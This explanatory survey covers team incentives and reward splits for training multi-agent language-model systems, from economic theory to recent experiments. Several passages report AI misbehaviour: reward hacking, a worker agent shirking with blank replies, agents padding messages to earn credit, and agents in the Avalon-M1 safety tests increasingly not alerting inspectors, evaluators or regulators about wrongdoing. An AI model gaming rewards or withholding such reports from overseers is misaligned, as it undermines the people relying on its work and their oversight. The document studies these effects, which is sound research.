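The theorem can also fail when workers dislike risk. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one worker when output is low. The spared worker receives what the others lose, so the budget balances. A risk-averse worker fears the likely punishment more than it values the small chance of a windfall. The contract would not help with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which is risk neutral.

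### Copying the reward to every worker

An engineer who trains all the workers can give each of them the whole team reward. In the example, each worker's reward would be x − a_i²/2, so each would choose an effort of 1. This has the same effect as anti-sharing, but the engineer needs neither fees nor an outsider who gains when the team fails. Holmström's theorem does not apply, because the copies of the team reward do not have to add up to the output.

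Dividing the reward can be harmless if the engineer divides the costs as well. Suppose each of three workers receives a third of the answer's value minus the full cost of its own searches. Each will search too little. If each instead receives a third of the value minus a third of the whole team's search costs, its reward is a third of the joint gain, so whatever maximises its reward also maximises the joint gain. An engineer can divide costs this way because software can measure compute, whereas a firm cannot divide one employee's tiredness among the others. The smaller reward still has a weaker effect if training also penalises departures from the model's earlier behaviour.

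Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, call a set of rewards *factored* if a change by one worker raises its own reward exactly when it raises the team's. Copied rewards meet this condition trivially. But the condition covers only changes by one worker at a time, so two workers can still get stuck with a poor way of working together if improving it requires both to switch at once.

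The larger problem is noise, since each worker's reward also depends on its teammates' work. If the team's result is the sum of n independent contributions with equal variance, each worker's own behaviour accounts for only 1/n of the variance in its reward. The worker then needs about n times as many trials to detect the effect of changing its behaviour as it would if it worked alone. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a system of 168 agents, where this fraction would be about 0.6%. Wolpert and Tumer compare the problem to stock options, which they say motivate employees better in small companies because employees of large companies can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

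### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to subtract what the team would have achieved without the worker. If z stands for the actions of the whole team and G(z) for the team reward, worker i receives

D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, c_i)

where z₋ᵢ stands for the other workers' actions and c_i is a fixed default that replaces worker i's action. The default can be doing nothing at all. They named the reward the "Wonderful Life Utility" after the Frank Capra film, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

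The subtracted term does not depend on what worker i does, so any change in its action changes D_i by exactly as much as it changes G. The worker therefore has the same incentive as under a copied reward, but much of the noise is removed. If the three reports add 4, 3 and 2 to the value of the answer, a copied reward gives every worker 9, while the difference reward gives them 4, 3 and 2. The last worker still receives 2 if its teammates perform worse. The noise cancels completely here only because the contributions are additive.

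Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, compared the difference reward with the team reward on a packing problem. Twenty learning programs each chose a bin for one item, and the aim was to use as few bins as possible without overfilling any. After 200 steps, the programs trained on the difference reward used 3.3 bins on average, and 72% of the runs came within one bin of the best result. The programs trained on the team reward used 7.8 bins on average, and none of their runs came that close. They also did worse than simulated annealing, a standard search method with no learning, which used 6.0.

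The choice of default can greatly affect the noise, but it does not affect the incentive. In another experiment from the same paper, 100 simulated people each chose three of four music formats. Subtracting the result of choosing no format, which is close to an established method in economics, worked far worse than subtracting the result of choosing all four, which is closer to what people normally did. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best term to subtract is the average team reward over all the actions the worker might have taken, with its teammates' actions held fixed. This average is harder to compute, and it changes as the worker learns.

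Calculating a worker's difference reward by removing that worker doesn't help in a chain where everyone is essential. If the system produces nothing without the planner, the planner's difference reward equals the whole team reward, including its noise. Replacing the planner's plan with an average one still gives a useful comparison.

Calculating a difference reward also requires knowing what reward the team would have received without the worker. A simulator can rerun the task without that worker, but otherwise the trainer needs an estimate. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that a wrong estimate does not change the average direction of training, provided that it does not depend on the worker's own output. But a wrong estimate can add noise, and a poor enough one is worse than subtracting nothing. With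 good estimates, a team of nine small language models learned faster when each worker received a difference reward than when each received a copy of the team reward.

### Shapley shares

Difference rewards do not generally add up to the team reward. A designer who wants shares that do could give the whole reward to the worker whose answer the system used. Ben-Gal and Tong illustrate the problem with this using an example where two workers each propose an answer and the system picks the first worker's with probability 0.8. If both answers are right, the first worker earns 0.8 on average, although the team would have done just as well without it. If only the second answer is right, the first worker earns nothing, but it isn't penalised for displacing the right answer 80% of the time, whereas its difference reward would average −0.8. Splitting the reward this way therefore trains workers to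 get their answers chosen, even over better ones.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a more careful balanced split. Imagine the workers joining the team one at a time, and record how much each adds when it joins. The Shapley value is a worker's average addition over all possible orders. If v(S) is what a group S achieves by itself and N is the whole team of n workers, worker i receives

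φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include worker i, |S| is the number of workers in S, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the workers in S join before i.

In the search for the novelist, let v be the percentage chance that the manager names the right woman. Suppose v is 30 with the prize list alone, and 0 with either the register of physicians or the obituaries alone. It is 90 with the prize list and at least one of the other two reports, and 30 with just the register and the obituaries.

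The prize-list worker adds 30 in the two of the six possible orders where it joins first, 90 in the two where it joins second, and 60 in the two where it joins last, so its average is 60. The register worker adds 60 if only the prize-list worker has joined before it, 30 if only the obituary worker has, and nothing in the other four orders, so its average is (60 + 30)/6 = 15. The obituary worker's average is also 15.

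| Rule | Prize list | Register | Obituaries | Sum | Keeps each worker's incentive right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied reward | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 | Yes |
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | Only if costs are shared too |
| Difference reward | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| Shapley value | 60 | 15 | 15 | 90 | Not always |

The register and obituary workers get difference rewards of zero because each makes the other unnecessary. Zero is accurate if the manager is deciding whether to drop one of them, but dropping both would cut the chance of a right answer from 90% to 30%. The Shapley value credits each with part of the 60 points they provide together. But Ben-Gal and Tong prove that fixed numbers for each worker can add up to the value of every possible group only if the workers never affect each other's contributions, so no such numbers exist for this team.

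Whether the Shapley value gives the right incentive depends on how the workers' efforts combine. If output is the sum of their efforts, each worker receives exactly what it adds, so the split is both balanced and efficient. This is consistent with Holmström's theorem because the calculation uses each worker's separate contribution as well as the total. If output is the product of two workers' efforts, neither produces anything alone, so each receives half. An extra unit of output then earns a worker only half its value, the same weak incentive as an equal split.

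Ben-Gal and Tong also consider a version that replaces an absent worker with its average behaviour instead of removing the worker. The Shapley value then points training in the right direction on average, even when the workers' efforts interact. The shares add up to the team's expected reward, given what the workers did, minus its usual level. They work as a training signal but would be a strange way to pay workers, because each worker's average pay would be zero however well it usually worked.

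Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A full calculation needs the value of every possible group of workers, which means 8 groups for three workers and 1,024 for ten. Difference rewards for ten workers need only the team's actual result and ten comparisons.

### When the shares have to add up after all

If the three workers belong to different companies, their rewards are real money. Dütting and colleagues suggest paying AI agents for performance, such as the profit from a marketing campaign, instead of by the token. A manager could not pay each of three such providers the full profit unless the providers first paid the manager large fees, which limited liability rules out.

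The manager also wants to keep part of the reward, which can weaken incentives further. In the example with two workers, a manager that offers each the same fixed share of output does best by offering each a quarter. Each worker then chooses an effort of 1/4, and output is 1/2. The joint gain is 0.44, compared with the 0.75 that equal partners would achieve without a manager.

When workers differ, equal shares may no longer be the best balanced split. Zuo shows that workers on fixed shares behave as if they were jointly maximising output minus the sum of each worker's cost divided by its share. A worker with a share of a third therefore acts as if its effort cost the team three times as much as it does. For given costs, this quantity is largest when shares are proportional to the square roots of the costs, so a worker whose effort costs four times as much as a colleague's should get twice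 the share. Zuo uses this result to derive guarantees for balanced linear shares, though maximising this quantity is not the same as maximising the joint gain.

*Multi-agent contract design with a budget* (2024) studies contracts under a stricter limit, a fixed budget. Suppose a manager has 1,000 hours of processor time to give its workers as a reward and must hand out all of it. If the shares depend only on the team's output, they add up to 1,000 whatever the output is, so if better results bring one worker more hours, they must bring another worker fewer. To motivate everyone, the manager needs some measure of each worker's own contribution, or the option of withholding hours when the team does badly.

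The problem can also arise inside a single laboratory, if the engineer deducts the penalty for an action from one worker's reward but divides the benefit among the team. Suppose that checking a fact carries a penalty of 0.3 for the worker and earns a team of two a reward of 0.5. A worker that receives half the benefit gains only 0.25, which is less than the penalty, so it skips the check. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave language models this kind of choice, and some of them switched to helping at almost exactly the share where helping began to increase their own net reward. The engineer can remove the conflict by giving the worker the full 0.5 or by splitting the 0.3 penalty equally between the two workers.

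## Reward splits used to train teams of language models

A laboratory that owns its whole team can give every worker the full team reward, but each worker then learns from a reward that mostly reflects its teammates' work. Engineers who train teams of language models have responded by leaving the workers out of training, accepting the noisy reward, or estimating each worker's contribution.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 84 works on training teams of language models and related subjects, and sorts the rewards into eight families. These range from a single reward for the whole team to separate rewards for each role, message or tool call, and most of the larger systems combine several. Of the 84 works, 23 attach a reward or credit signal to individual agents, 8 to the manager's decisions and only 2 to single messages.

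### Training only the manager

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, avoids having to divide credit among workers by training only the manager. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on that model, describes a manager that creates workers, gives them subtasks and combines their results. The workers are earlier versions of the same model with fixed weights. Moonshot froze them because the final answer does not show which workers did well, as in the search for the novelist, and because training everyone at once risked instability. With the workers frozen, the learning algorithm treats a worker's output as part of the manager's environment, like a web page the manager has read.

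The manager's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. r_parallel rewards the manager for creating workers. Without it, training tends to produce a manager that does everything itself, which the report calls *serial collapse*. But a manager can earn r_parallel by creating many workers with nothing useful to do, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict from a bonus for delegating. r_finish is meant to prevent this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the workers complete.

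Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.3, r_parallel is 1 whenever the manager creates workers, and workers without a real task never finish anything. Early in training, the manager is still bad at dividing work, so it gets the best results by working alone.

| What the manager does | Chance of a right answer | Result only | Result and r_parallel | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
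| Creates workers with nothing to do | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Divides the task, and 90% of subtasks finish | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

Each version of the reward favours a different row. Only the full version gives the manager an incentive to practise dividing tasks while it is still better at working alone.

If the extra terms stayed, they could lead the manager to hand out trivial subtasks that are sure to finish, or to divide a task that one agent would do better. The engineers therefore lower λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. If the manager has by then learned to divide tasks well enough to be right 80% of the time, it will keep doing so when only the result is rewarded. Moonshot has not published the schedule for lowering them, and Zhang found no theory of how to set one. Zhang's survey describes r_parallel as a reward for finishing faster than a single agent would, but the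 technical report defines it as a reward for creating workers, so the manager can earn it without saving any time.

Speed enters through a limit on what the report calls *critical steps*:

critical steps = Σ_t [S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t)]

At each stage t, S_main is the number of steps the manager takes and S_sub,i is the number worker i takes. The critical steps are the manager's steps plus those of the slowest worker at each stage. If the manager uses one step to send out three workers, who take 12, 8 and 20 steps, and then one step to answer, the run has 42 total steps but 22 critical steps. Splitting the longest job into two of 10 steps lowers the critical steps to 14 and leaves the total at 42. An extra worker that wastes 5 steps raises the total to 47 but leaves the critical steps at 14. The limit therefore encourages an even division of work. It gives the manager no reason to add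 useless workers, but it doesn't penalize adding them either, even though someone has to pay for the compute they use.

The engineers also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as downloading many files or searching many sources, but never told the manager to delegate. On broad searches, the system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wanted items it found with the share of its finds that were correct, was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. Because the comparison is with a single agent, these figures measure the benefit of the whole arrangement and don't show whether this reward works better than another.

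### One outcome reward for a manager and a worker

ReMA, introduced by Wan and colleagues in 2025, trains both a manager and a worker to solve mathematics problems. The manager decides what to do next, the worker carries out the calculation, and they take turns until the manager declares the problem finished. Both are the same network given different instructions. Each turn gets the same credit, which depends only on whether the final answer is right.

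Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the worker in this system gradually stopped contributing. It sent back blank replies, or copied and summarised what the manager had written. In one case, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The manager did the whole calculation but overlooked the second E, so it got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The worker returned a blank, and when the manager asked for the final answer, the worker wrote 2,520.

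The researchers measured each party's influence by blocking the network's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both parties' messages had a substantial effect. During training with ReMA, the worker's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the manager's grew.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the trained pair 74.4%. Telling the worker never to give trivial replies raised the trained pair's score to 75.6%. The drop of 0.6 points is only three problems, so comparing the pair with a single model trained by a similar method gives stronger evidence. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The last column gives the scores of a repaired system, Dr. MAMR.

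| Model size (parameters) | Untrained pair | ReMA | Single trained model | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

ReMA's training did help on average, but the pair would have done better as one model.

Zhang and colleagues trace the worker's decline to a detail of the learning algorithm. The algorithm, a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), runs the system several times on each problem and gives every run an advantage, which is positive if the run did better than the others and negative if it did worse. To stop long exchanges from dominating, ReMA divides each run's effect on the weights by its number of turns T. If Z_t is the change that turn t would cause without this division, the actual change is

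g_t = Z_t/T

Now take two runs that begin identically and earn the same final reward, one ending after T_S turns and the other after T_L. The sizes of their effects on a given turn compare as

|g_t(short)| / |g_t(long)| = (T_L/T_S)/κ, where κ = |Z_t(long)| / |Z_t(short)|

The short run has the larger effect whenever κ is less than T_L/T_S. If the short run has 2 turns, the long run has 6, and κ = 1, a successful short run strengthens the choices that led to it three times as much as a successful long one. Runs with blank or copied replies were shorter throughout the first 20 training steps. So if the manager can solve a problem by itself, a blank reply ends the exchange early, and training reinforces it more strongly than a reply that does some of the work.

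The proof does not show that training always drifts towards short exchanges. Zhang and colleagues write that the algorithm penalises short failures less than long ones, but under their formula it penalises them more, because dividing by a smaller number enlarges penalties as well as rewards. Short runs therefore count for more, which favours them when they succeed. The experimental evidence for the diagnosis is that restoring the division in the repaired system lowered its score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 52.3% to 47.9%.

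The reward did not penalize effort, although the worker's behaviour looks like shirking. The worker received the full team reward, with no deduction for tokens, so Holmström's theorem about teams does not apply. A larger bonus for right answers would therefore not help. GRPO in its usual form would also cancel out the increase, because it rescales the rewards within each group of runs.

Dr. MAMR removes the division and adds two signals to each step's credit:

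A_step = A + 0.1 C + 0.1 I

A is the advantage from the final answer. C measures how much the step affected the next one, averaged over steps that expressed nearly the same idea in other runs, so that the estimate does not depend on one wording. I applies when the worker discards its earlier replies and starts again. Workers have this option because long exchanges can leave a model stuck on an early mistake. I is positive if ignoring the earlier replies makes the model more confident in a right final answer or less confident in a wrong one, and negative in the opposite cases.

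With these changes, the 7-billion-parameter system reached 78.4% on MATH500, and the worker's influence grew during training instead of vanishing. Training was also more stable. ReMA's reward on the training problems collapsed to zero after about 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's did not. Correcting the division accounted for only part of the improvement, since removing C from the repaired system lowered its OlympiadBench score to 45.3% and removing the option to restart lowered it to 50.6%.

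The signal C can credit a confident mistake, because the mistake also affects what comes next. C has a small weight, so the final answer remains the main source of credit. The researchers also tried the more obvious method of giving each turn its own credit by having a separate model grade it. That system collapsed after 30 training steps, which they attributed to reward hacking.

### One collective reward for a whole organisation

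Moonshot froze its workers because it expected shared credit to be too ambiguous, but Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained every agent on shared credit in *Avalon-M1*, with teams of up to nine agents and runs that could last five hours. A manager, called the CEO, hires up to eight specialists and gives each a role. All the agents are copies of one model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. They share files and a message board, and each agent can read everything its teammates have read or written.

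The reward for a run is the sum of all the rewards that any agent in it collects:

R = Σ_k Σ_t r_k,t

where r_k,t is the reward that agent k receives at step t. The learning algorithm compares R with the results of other runs on the same task and applies the resulting advantage to every token that any agent wrote. A misleading report gets full credit whenever the team wins, but it also makes winning less likely, so the training still discourages such reports if there are enough runs. Zarov and colleagues used 16 runs of each task, with 200 tasks per update at first and up to 900 later. That is between 3,200 and 14,400 runs for each change to the weights.

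A team reward does not encourage agents to work in parallel if one agent could earn the same reward slowly. The researchers therefore stopped every run at a deadline, which rose from 2 hours to just over 5, and counted only the reward earned by then. Most of the longer tasks gave partial credit, for example for the proportion of tests that a program passed. The researchers also subtracted a penalty when the manager hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed. This penalty serves the same purpose as Moonshot's r_parallel, so the experiment does not show how many workers a manager would hire if it were rewarded only for results.

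Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The trained model did better with eight specialists than alone on 12 of the 16, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher with them. Two other models, one built from the same base, did worse in the same organisation than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. They may have been unfamiliar with its tools, but putting a model into an organisation was not enough by itself to improve its scores.

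An organisation also usually uses 4 to 8 times as many tokens as a single agent. Zarov and colleagues therefore added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked independently and another copy of the model picked the best of their answers.

| Task | One agent | Manager with up to eight specialists | One agent, equal tokens | Eight independent agents |
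|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Hard web searches (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, a single agent given as many tokens as the organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain. The independent agents came within a point of the organisation on average. They did better on tasks such as web searches, where one of eight attempts often succeeds and a reader can recognise it, and worse on tasks that require dividing the work or combining its parts. The organisation's clearer advantage was speed. At fixed generation speeds, it needed an estimated 48 minutes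 for an olympiad problem, compared with 132 for the single agent with equal tokens. Across 12 benchmarks, it was about three times as fast as that agent and nearly twice as fast as the independent agents.

The organisations also changed their structure during training. At first every specialist reported to the CEO. In tasks that involved building software, lead roles such as "Lead Engineer" grew from about 1% of hires to 11%. Specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as another colleague's, and the CEO read it 25 times as often as other specialists' work. But the lead was mainly a builder, with 6.5% of its actions spent on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists. The share of plans that gave each specialist a separate component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%.

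The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose, from 10% to nearly 60%. A shared reward gives an agent as much credit for a teammate's progress as for its own, which plausibly explains the increase. However, Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison group on individual rewards, so some of the increase may have other causes.

They also tested how the agents behaved when something was wrong, at ten points in the training with 30 runs of each scenario. The agents almost always refused to do harm, but in two of the three scenarios they largely stopped telling anyone outside the team about the problem.

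In the first scenario, the agents could take control away from a human committee, but none of the 2,400 agents did. At step 50, at least one agent in every run raised a concern with an independent inspector. From step 100 onwards, this happened in at most 7% of runs. In the second scenario, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack that would win credit for an unsolvable task. The agents never attacked, but the share of runs in which at least one of them alerted the evaluation team fell from 77% at step 50 to 20% at step 100, and to 3% or less from step 150.

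In the third scenario, engineers were asked to sign a falsified safety report. At least 99% refused at every stage. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to about 37%, recovered to 68% by step 190, and ended at 53%. The researchers found no significant change over the whole training.

The agents usually still recognised what was wrong. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, but in only 70% at step 200. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. This would resemble the neglect of unmeasured work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. Training a single agent on the same tasks might have had the same effect, but the researchers lacked the compute to test this.

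### Estimating each agent's contribution

An agent in such a team would learn more about its own work from a difference reward than from a shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong measured how much this helps in practice. In their experiments, the agents were several copies of a small Llama model, all answering the same school mathematics problem. A program called a router picked one answer, and only that answer received a grade. With a shared reward, every agent received this grade. The router picked each agent's answer only some of the time, so much of the agent's reward was luck.

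Since subtracting an estimate of the team's score without the agent leaves the average direction of training unchanged, it can help only by reducing noise. Ben-Gal and Tong split the noise of such a signal into three parts:

noise = F + E[w̄(β − B*)²] + E[wζ²]

F is a minimum that no signal of this kind can avoid. The second part is zero when β, the amount the signal subtracts, equals B*, the best amount to subtract. In the third part, ζ is the luck or estimation error that remains once all the answers are given. The weight w measures how strongly an answer affects the network's parameters, and w̄ is its average for the problem. For a shared reward, β is 0, which is usually far from B*. A contribution estimate brings β closer to B*, but it may add more error through ζ than it removes.

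That is what happened with their first estimate. To work out how the team would have done without one agent, the trainer needs grades for answers that the router did not pick. The estimate uses predicted grades for these answers, and the predictions are corrected whenever a real grade is available. An answer that the router picks only 2% of the time is graded about once in 50 runs, so each correction is multiplied by 50. After 25 updates, this estimate was 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward. After 150 updates, when the router had become confident and seldom picked some of the agents, it was 15 times as noisy. The exact contribution, which the researchers could compute only by grading every answer, was about a third as noisy as the shared reward.

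They then designed a signal that leaves out these large corrections when it estimates the team's score without the agent. It predicts whether an answer is right from how many of the other answers to the same problem agree with it. This lowered the noise to 0.73 times that of the shared reward. The signal is no longer an unbiased measure of the agent's contribution, but the average direction of training is still right.

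With three agents, the lower noise did not improve training. After 500 updates in each of seven trials, the agents with the shared reward had improved by 4.6 percentage points on average, those with the quieter signal by 3.3 and those with the first estimate by 3.4. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the quieter signal, apparently too small a difference to matter.

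Shared rewards are noisier in larger teams. In measurements before training, a contribution estimate had 0.41 times the shared reward's noise with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. To test whether this noise affects learning, Ben-Gal and Tong built teams of nine that contained three identical copies of each of two trained agents. One copy of each learned from the shared reward, one from the contribution estimate, and one from *winner-take-all*, which trains an agent only when the router picks its answer. The copies in a team received the same problems and the same grades, so any later difference between them came from the training signal. The router picked answers at random, which limited the corrections in the contribution estimate to a factor of nine.

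The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and, in brackets, the number of copies that ended more than five points below the untrained model.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
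| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

At the three lowest learning rates, the copy trained with the contribution estimate beat the copy trained with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Its best learning rate was also twice that of the shared-reward copy, because noise limits how far training can safely move the weights in one step. For the simplest learning algorithm, a step improves the team on average if the learning rate is below a limit inversely proportional to the average squared size of the update, so halving that average doubles the limit. With each signal at its own best rate, the contribution estimate gained 5.5 points more than the shared reward, but the uncertainty interval is wide, from 0.1 to 20 points.

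The contribution estimate beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which could still be chance. The test was unusually favourable to winner-take-all because the router picked agents at random, so an agent could not improve its chance of being picked at a better colleague's expense.

All of this training used one small model and one set of school problems, and the nine agents never exchanged messages. When the researchers added the rescaling that GRPO usually applies to rewards, the signal that had been less noisy than the shared reward became 1.92 times as noisy. Many teams of language models train with some form of GRPO, so an engineer would have to check the noise again before relying on this result.

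### When finer credit pays

A shared reward trained Avalon-M1 well but trained the team in the nine-agent experiment badly, although both teams had up to nine agents. A likely reason is the number of runs. Averaging over independent runs reduces noise in proportion to their number, so cutting a signal's noise to a tenth helps about as much as using ten times as many runs. Zarov and colleagues had thousands of runs for each update and did not need a less noisy signal to make progress. They do not claim that such a signal would have been useless, and they trained no version with credit for individual agents. They also doubt that a shared reward alone would be practical for teams of hundreds.

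Finer credit should therefore save the most when a team is large and each run is expensive, but it is also hardest to obtain under those conditions. Rerunning five hours of work without one specialist is expensive, so a trainer would have to predict the result instead. This would be much harder for an organisation whose members read each other's work all day than predicting whether an unpicked answer to a school problem was right.

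How the finer credit enters the reward also matters. Subtracting an estimate that doesn't depend on the agent's own output gives the agent nothing new to exploit, but a bonus for creating workers, influencing a colleague or pleasing a judge gives it another goal to pursue. Moonshot phases out its two extra terms for this reason, which probably also explains why the system with graded turns collapsed. Zhang's survey describes similar trouble in other systems, including agents that pad their messages or make needless tool calls because these earn partial credit. Zhang also noticed that reported gains over a method's own baseline tend to be smaller for methods with many extra terms than for simpler ones, though the experiments differ too much to confirm the pattern. Designers had set the weights by hand in every mixed reward that Zhang reviewed.

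Even perfect credit assignment would not fix some faults. If ReMA had used an exact difference reward for its worker, it would still have divided that reward by the number of turns. If a report to a regulator adds nothing to the team reward, its difference reward is zero or less, however accurately the trainer computes it. Zarov and colleagues intend to reward such reports directly in later experiments.

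## Contracts over many steps, learned by reinforcement learning

Zarov and colleagues could choose any reward for their agents because they owned them all. A manager that hires another company's agent has to pay for the behaviour it wants. In a long job, what the worker does at one step affects which tasks come next and what it can earn from them, so the manager cannot work out each step's contract separately.

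Ivanov and colleagues place a hidden-action problem in every state of a Markov decision process. In each state s, the manager offers a contract that sets a payment b(o) for each outcome o, and the worker responds with an action a that the manager cannot observe. The action determines the probabilities of the outcomes, and the outcome determines the probabilities of the next state. Each side tries to maximise its own total reward over the whole job, with the payments added to the worker's reward and subtracted from the manager's.

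Because the worker's policy takes the contract as an input, it gives an action even for contracts that the manager never offers.

### A job with two steps

In Ivanov and colleagues' example, the worker can take a free action or one that costs 4/5. The costly action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.9, and the free one does so with probability 0.1. A good outcome is worth 14/9 to the manager, and a bad one is worth nothing.

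If this is the last step of the job, the one-shot calculation applies. The worker will take the costly action for a bonus b, paid on a good outcome, if 0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b, so the smallest bonus that works is 1. The manager then keeps 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5 on average, and the worker earns a rent of 0.1. Without a bonus, the worker would take the free action and the manager would get about 0.16.

Now suppose the same choice comes once before. A good first outcome leads to one final state and a bad first outcome to another. Let U_good and U_bad be what the worker expects to gain in those two states. At the first step it takes the costly action if

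0.9(b + U_good) + 0.1U_bad − 0.8 ≥ 0.1(b + U_good) + 0.9U_bad

which simplifies to b ≥ 1 − (U_good − U_bad).

If both final states offer the usual rent of 0.1, the rents cancel and the first bonus is again 1. If the job ends after a bad first outcome, U_bad is zero and a bonus of 0.9 is enough, because the chance to earn the later rent also motivates the worker. If only the bad outcome leads to a second step, the manager must pay a bonus of 1.1, because the worker gives up the later rent by succeeding.

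With a bonus of 1 in all three states, the manager earns 1 over the whole job and the worker earns 0.2. This is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning that in every state that could arise, the manager offers the contract that is best for it from then on, and the worker gives its best response.

### Training the two sides in turn

Working backwards from the final states, as in the calculation above, requires knowing all the probabilities and visiting every state, which is impractical in a large task. Ivanov and colleagues reach the same equilibrium by alternating between two ordinary reinforcement-learning problems. Starting with contracts that pay nothing, they hold the contracts fixed and train the worker until it does as well as it can, then hold the worker's policy fixed and train the manager. They repeat the two stages until the contracts stop changing.

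After the first round, the contracts in the final states are correct, because no later payments affect the worker there and its policy covers every contract the manager might try. The contracts one step earlier may still be wrong, because the worker learned its policy when the manager paid nothing in the final states. In the second round, the worker trains with the correct final payments, so the manager can set the contracts one step earlier correctly. Each further round corrects one more step. If the steps are numbered from 0 to T, the process ends after at most T + 1 rounds, or two for the two-step job.

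The proof requires the job to have a last step. Ivanov and colleagues also describe an endless job in which the algorithm cycles. The worker moves between two states, and the manager earns 1.5 whenever the worker switches. Leaving the first state takes effort that costs the worker 1. The manager calculates that a bonus of 1.25 will get the worker to leave. But the prospect of earning that bonus makes the first state more attractive, so the worker now wants about 1.65 to leave it. The manager finds this too expensive and offers nothing, and the cycle starts again.

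Training the manager has a difficulty of its own, since it can choose from infinitely many contracts in each state. Ivanov and colleagues therefore train one network to estimate the manager's best return if it gets the worker to take action a. The manager picks the action with the highest estimate, and a linear program finds the cheapest payments that secure it:

minimise Σ_o p(o | s, a) b(o)

subject to Σ_o p(o | s, a) b(o) + Q̄(s, a) ≥ Σ_o p(o | s, a′) b(o) + Q̄(s, a′) for every other action a′, and b(o) ≥ 0 for every o

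This is the one-shot program, except that Q̄(s, a) replaces the cost of the action. Q̄(s, a) is the worker's expected gain from the action, now and later, excluding the payment at the current step. At the first step of the example, Q̄ is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 for the costly action and 0.1 for the free one. The bonus has to make up the difference of 0.8, which again gives b = 1. A second network estimates Q̄.

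### Committing to a whole plan

The manager in the example can do better if it settles its whole plan in advance and the worker believes it. Economists call the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Suppose the manager announces that it will pay nothing at the second step if the first outcome is bad. U_bad is then zero, and the first bonus falls to 0.9. The manager now earns 1.056 over the job and the worker earns 0.1. (Ivanov and colleagues give the manager's figure as 1.04. They count the unpaid final state as worth nothing, but the free action still succeeds there one time in ten.)

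The two sides together earn 1.156, compared with 1.2 before. A worker that makes the effort still has a bad first outcome one time in ten, and it then has no reason to do work that would have been worth doing. The manager would also gain at that point by breaking its word and offering a bonus of 1, and a worker that expects this will ignore the threat.

Promises have the same weakness. The manager could replace both payments with a single bonus of 2 for two good outcomes in a row and still earn 1.056. But after the first good outcome, a bonus of 1 is enough to motivate the remaining effort, so a manager that decided again at that point would offer only 1.

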